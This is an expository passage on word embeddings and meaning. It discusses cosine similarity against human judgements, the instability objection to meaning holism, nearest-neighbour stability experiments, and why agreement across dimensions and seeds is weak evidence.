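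The odd-one-out task partly answers Goodman's objection, because the third object supplies the context. People may pair a dolphin with an alligator when the third object is a teapot, but not when it is a whale. The similarity of two objects is then how often people pair them, averaged over all possible third objects. This is well defined, although it depends on which objects are in the collection.

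Human ratings are therefore more useful for checking cosines than for choosing the number of dimensions. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared BERT's cosines with human judgements and found that the cosine understates the similarity of frequent words, even after they controlled for words with several meanings. Comparing BERT's cosines only with each other would have given no reason to suspect this.

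### Unstable meaning

Philosophers raise a related objection to any theory in which a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. If every word's meaning depends on all the others, a change to one changes them all. No two people have the same vocabulary, so they could never mean the same thing by a word, and it would be a mystery how they communicate. This is called the instability objection to meaning holism. Word vectors seem open to it because new text can alter every coordinate.

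Grindrod and colleagues reply that a word's meaning lies in its relations to nearby words, not in its coordinates, and that these relations can stay the same when the coordinates change. On this view, spaces with different numbers of dimensions can be compared, which Fodor and Lepore had thought impossible. If a word keeps its 100 nearest neighbours in two such spaces, that is a reason to think both represent it similarly.

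One test of how stable neighbours are started with a table of raw counts from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, about 522,000 words long, and then added a Hemingway story of under 1,500 words. *Know* occurs 1,405 times in the novel and 3 times in the story. All its cosines changed slightly, but its nine nearest words stayed the same and in the same order. *Glass* occurs twice in the novel and five times in the story, which takes place in a café. All nine of its nearest words were replaced, with *chandeliers*, *prisms* and *brocade* giving way to *saucer*, *waiter* and *table*.

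They then trained CBOW vectors on 143 million words of Wikipedia, with and without the 21 million words of the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. *Can* kept all ten of its nearest neighbours. *Atomism*, which occurs 9 times in the Wikipedia articles and 662 times in the encyclopedia, kept seven, which Grindrod and colleagues count as a noticeable change. But Burdick and colleagues found about the same overlap for *rock* between models trained on different samples of Wikipedia, so the change to *atomism* might be due to chance. Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge that training is partly random and advise treating the results with caution.

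The experiments show that common words keep their neighbours when a corpus grows, but they don't vary the number of dimensions, which was the case Fodor and Lepore raised. Halving the dimensions of finished word vectors can replace a large share of a word's nearest neighbours. If a word's meaning is its neighbours, a change that large is a change of meaning, unless some loss of neighbours is tolerable.

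Grindrod and colleagues ask how much difference is tolerable for communication. They suggest that success may be a matter of degree, as when someone who likes peas gets marrowfat peas for dinner and only then discovers the misunderstanding. Or there may be a threshold, which one could find only by observing when people complain. Neither answer gives a threshold for comparing two word spaces, because there are no complaints to observe.

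### Trusting only what holds across spaces

A natural response is to trust a claim about closeness only if it holds for many numbers of dimensions and many random seeds. For example, a researcher might accept that *spinach* is closer to *chard* than to *asphalt* only if this holds at 100, 200, 300 and 400 dimensions, with five seeds each. Goodman's remark about matching maps supports this kind of rule.

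Requiring several runs to agree removes accidents of a single run, but not errors caused by the corpus. Suppose a researcher examines 900 pairs of words that are not really close. Something odd about the corpus makes 45 of them look close in every run, and each of the other 855 has a 10% chance of looking close in any one run. One run gives about 130 false results, and requiring five runs to agree cuts them to about 45. Fifty runs would still give 45, because every run learns from the same text.

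Agreement among spaces built from one corpus is therefore not independent evidence about meaning. An exact SVD passes the seed part of the rule automatically, because its result doesn't depend on a seed. *Hot* and *cold* are likely to be close at every size and with every seed, although their meanings are opposite. A bias such as the one Zhou and colleagues found for frequent words could also pass the rule.

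Spaces of different sizes also share much the same strong directions, which accounts for part of the agreement between them. Those directions tend to reflect broad distinctions of subject, so claims about finer distinctions are less likely to hold across sizes, even when they are true.

For example, the neighbours of *race* in Nalisnick and Ravi's model switched from car racing to the anthropological sense when the vectors were longer. The rule would probably reject both sets of neighbours, although both reflect real meanings of the word. Words that fail the rule may therefore still be related, which is a reason to look at the individual spaces.

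The researcher also has to choose the range of sizes. Almost everything passes if the range is 290 to 310 dimensions, and very little would pass if it were 2 to 30,000. Yin and Shen's intervals are one principled choice, but they depend on the weighting just as the single number does. A range is still easier to defend than a single number, because small changes to its ends should matter less.

A stricter rule would also require varying the weighting exponent, the training method and especially the corpus, since only new text can expose the 45 false pairs in the example. Agreement between an encyclopedia and a collection of conversations is better evidence than agreement between two seeds, because the two sources are unlikely to share the same accidental patterns. Such agreement is also harder to get, since a new kind of text often changes a word's neighbours much more than a new seed does.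 Some of that change comes from a real difference in how the two texts use the word, so a pair that is close in only one of them may still be similar in that kind of text.
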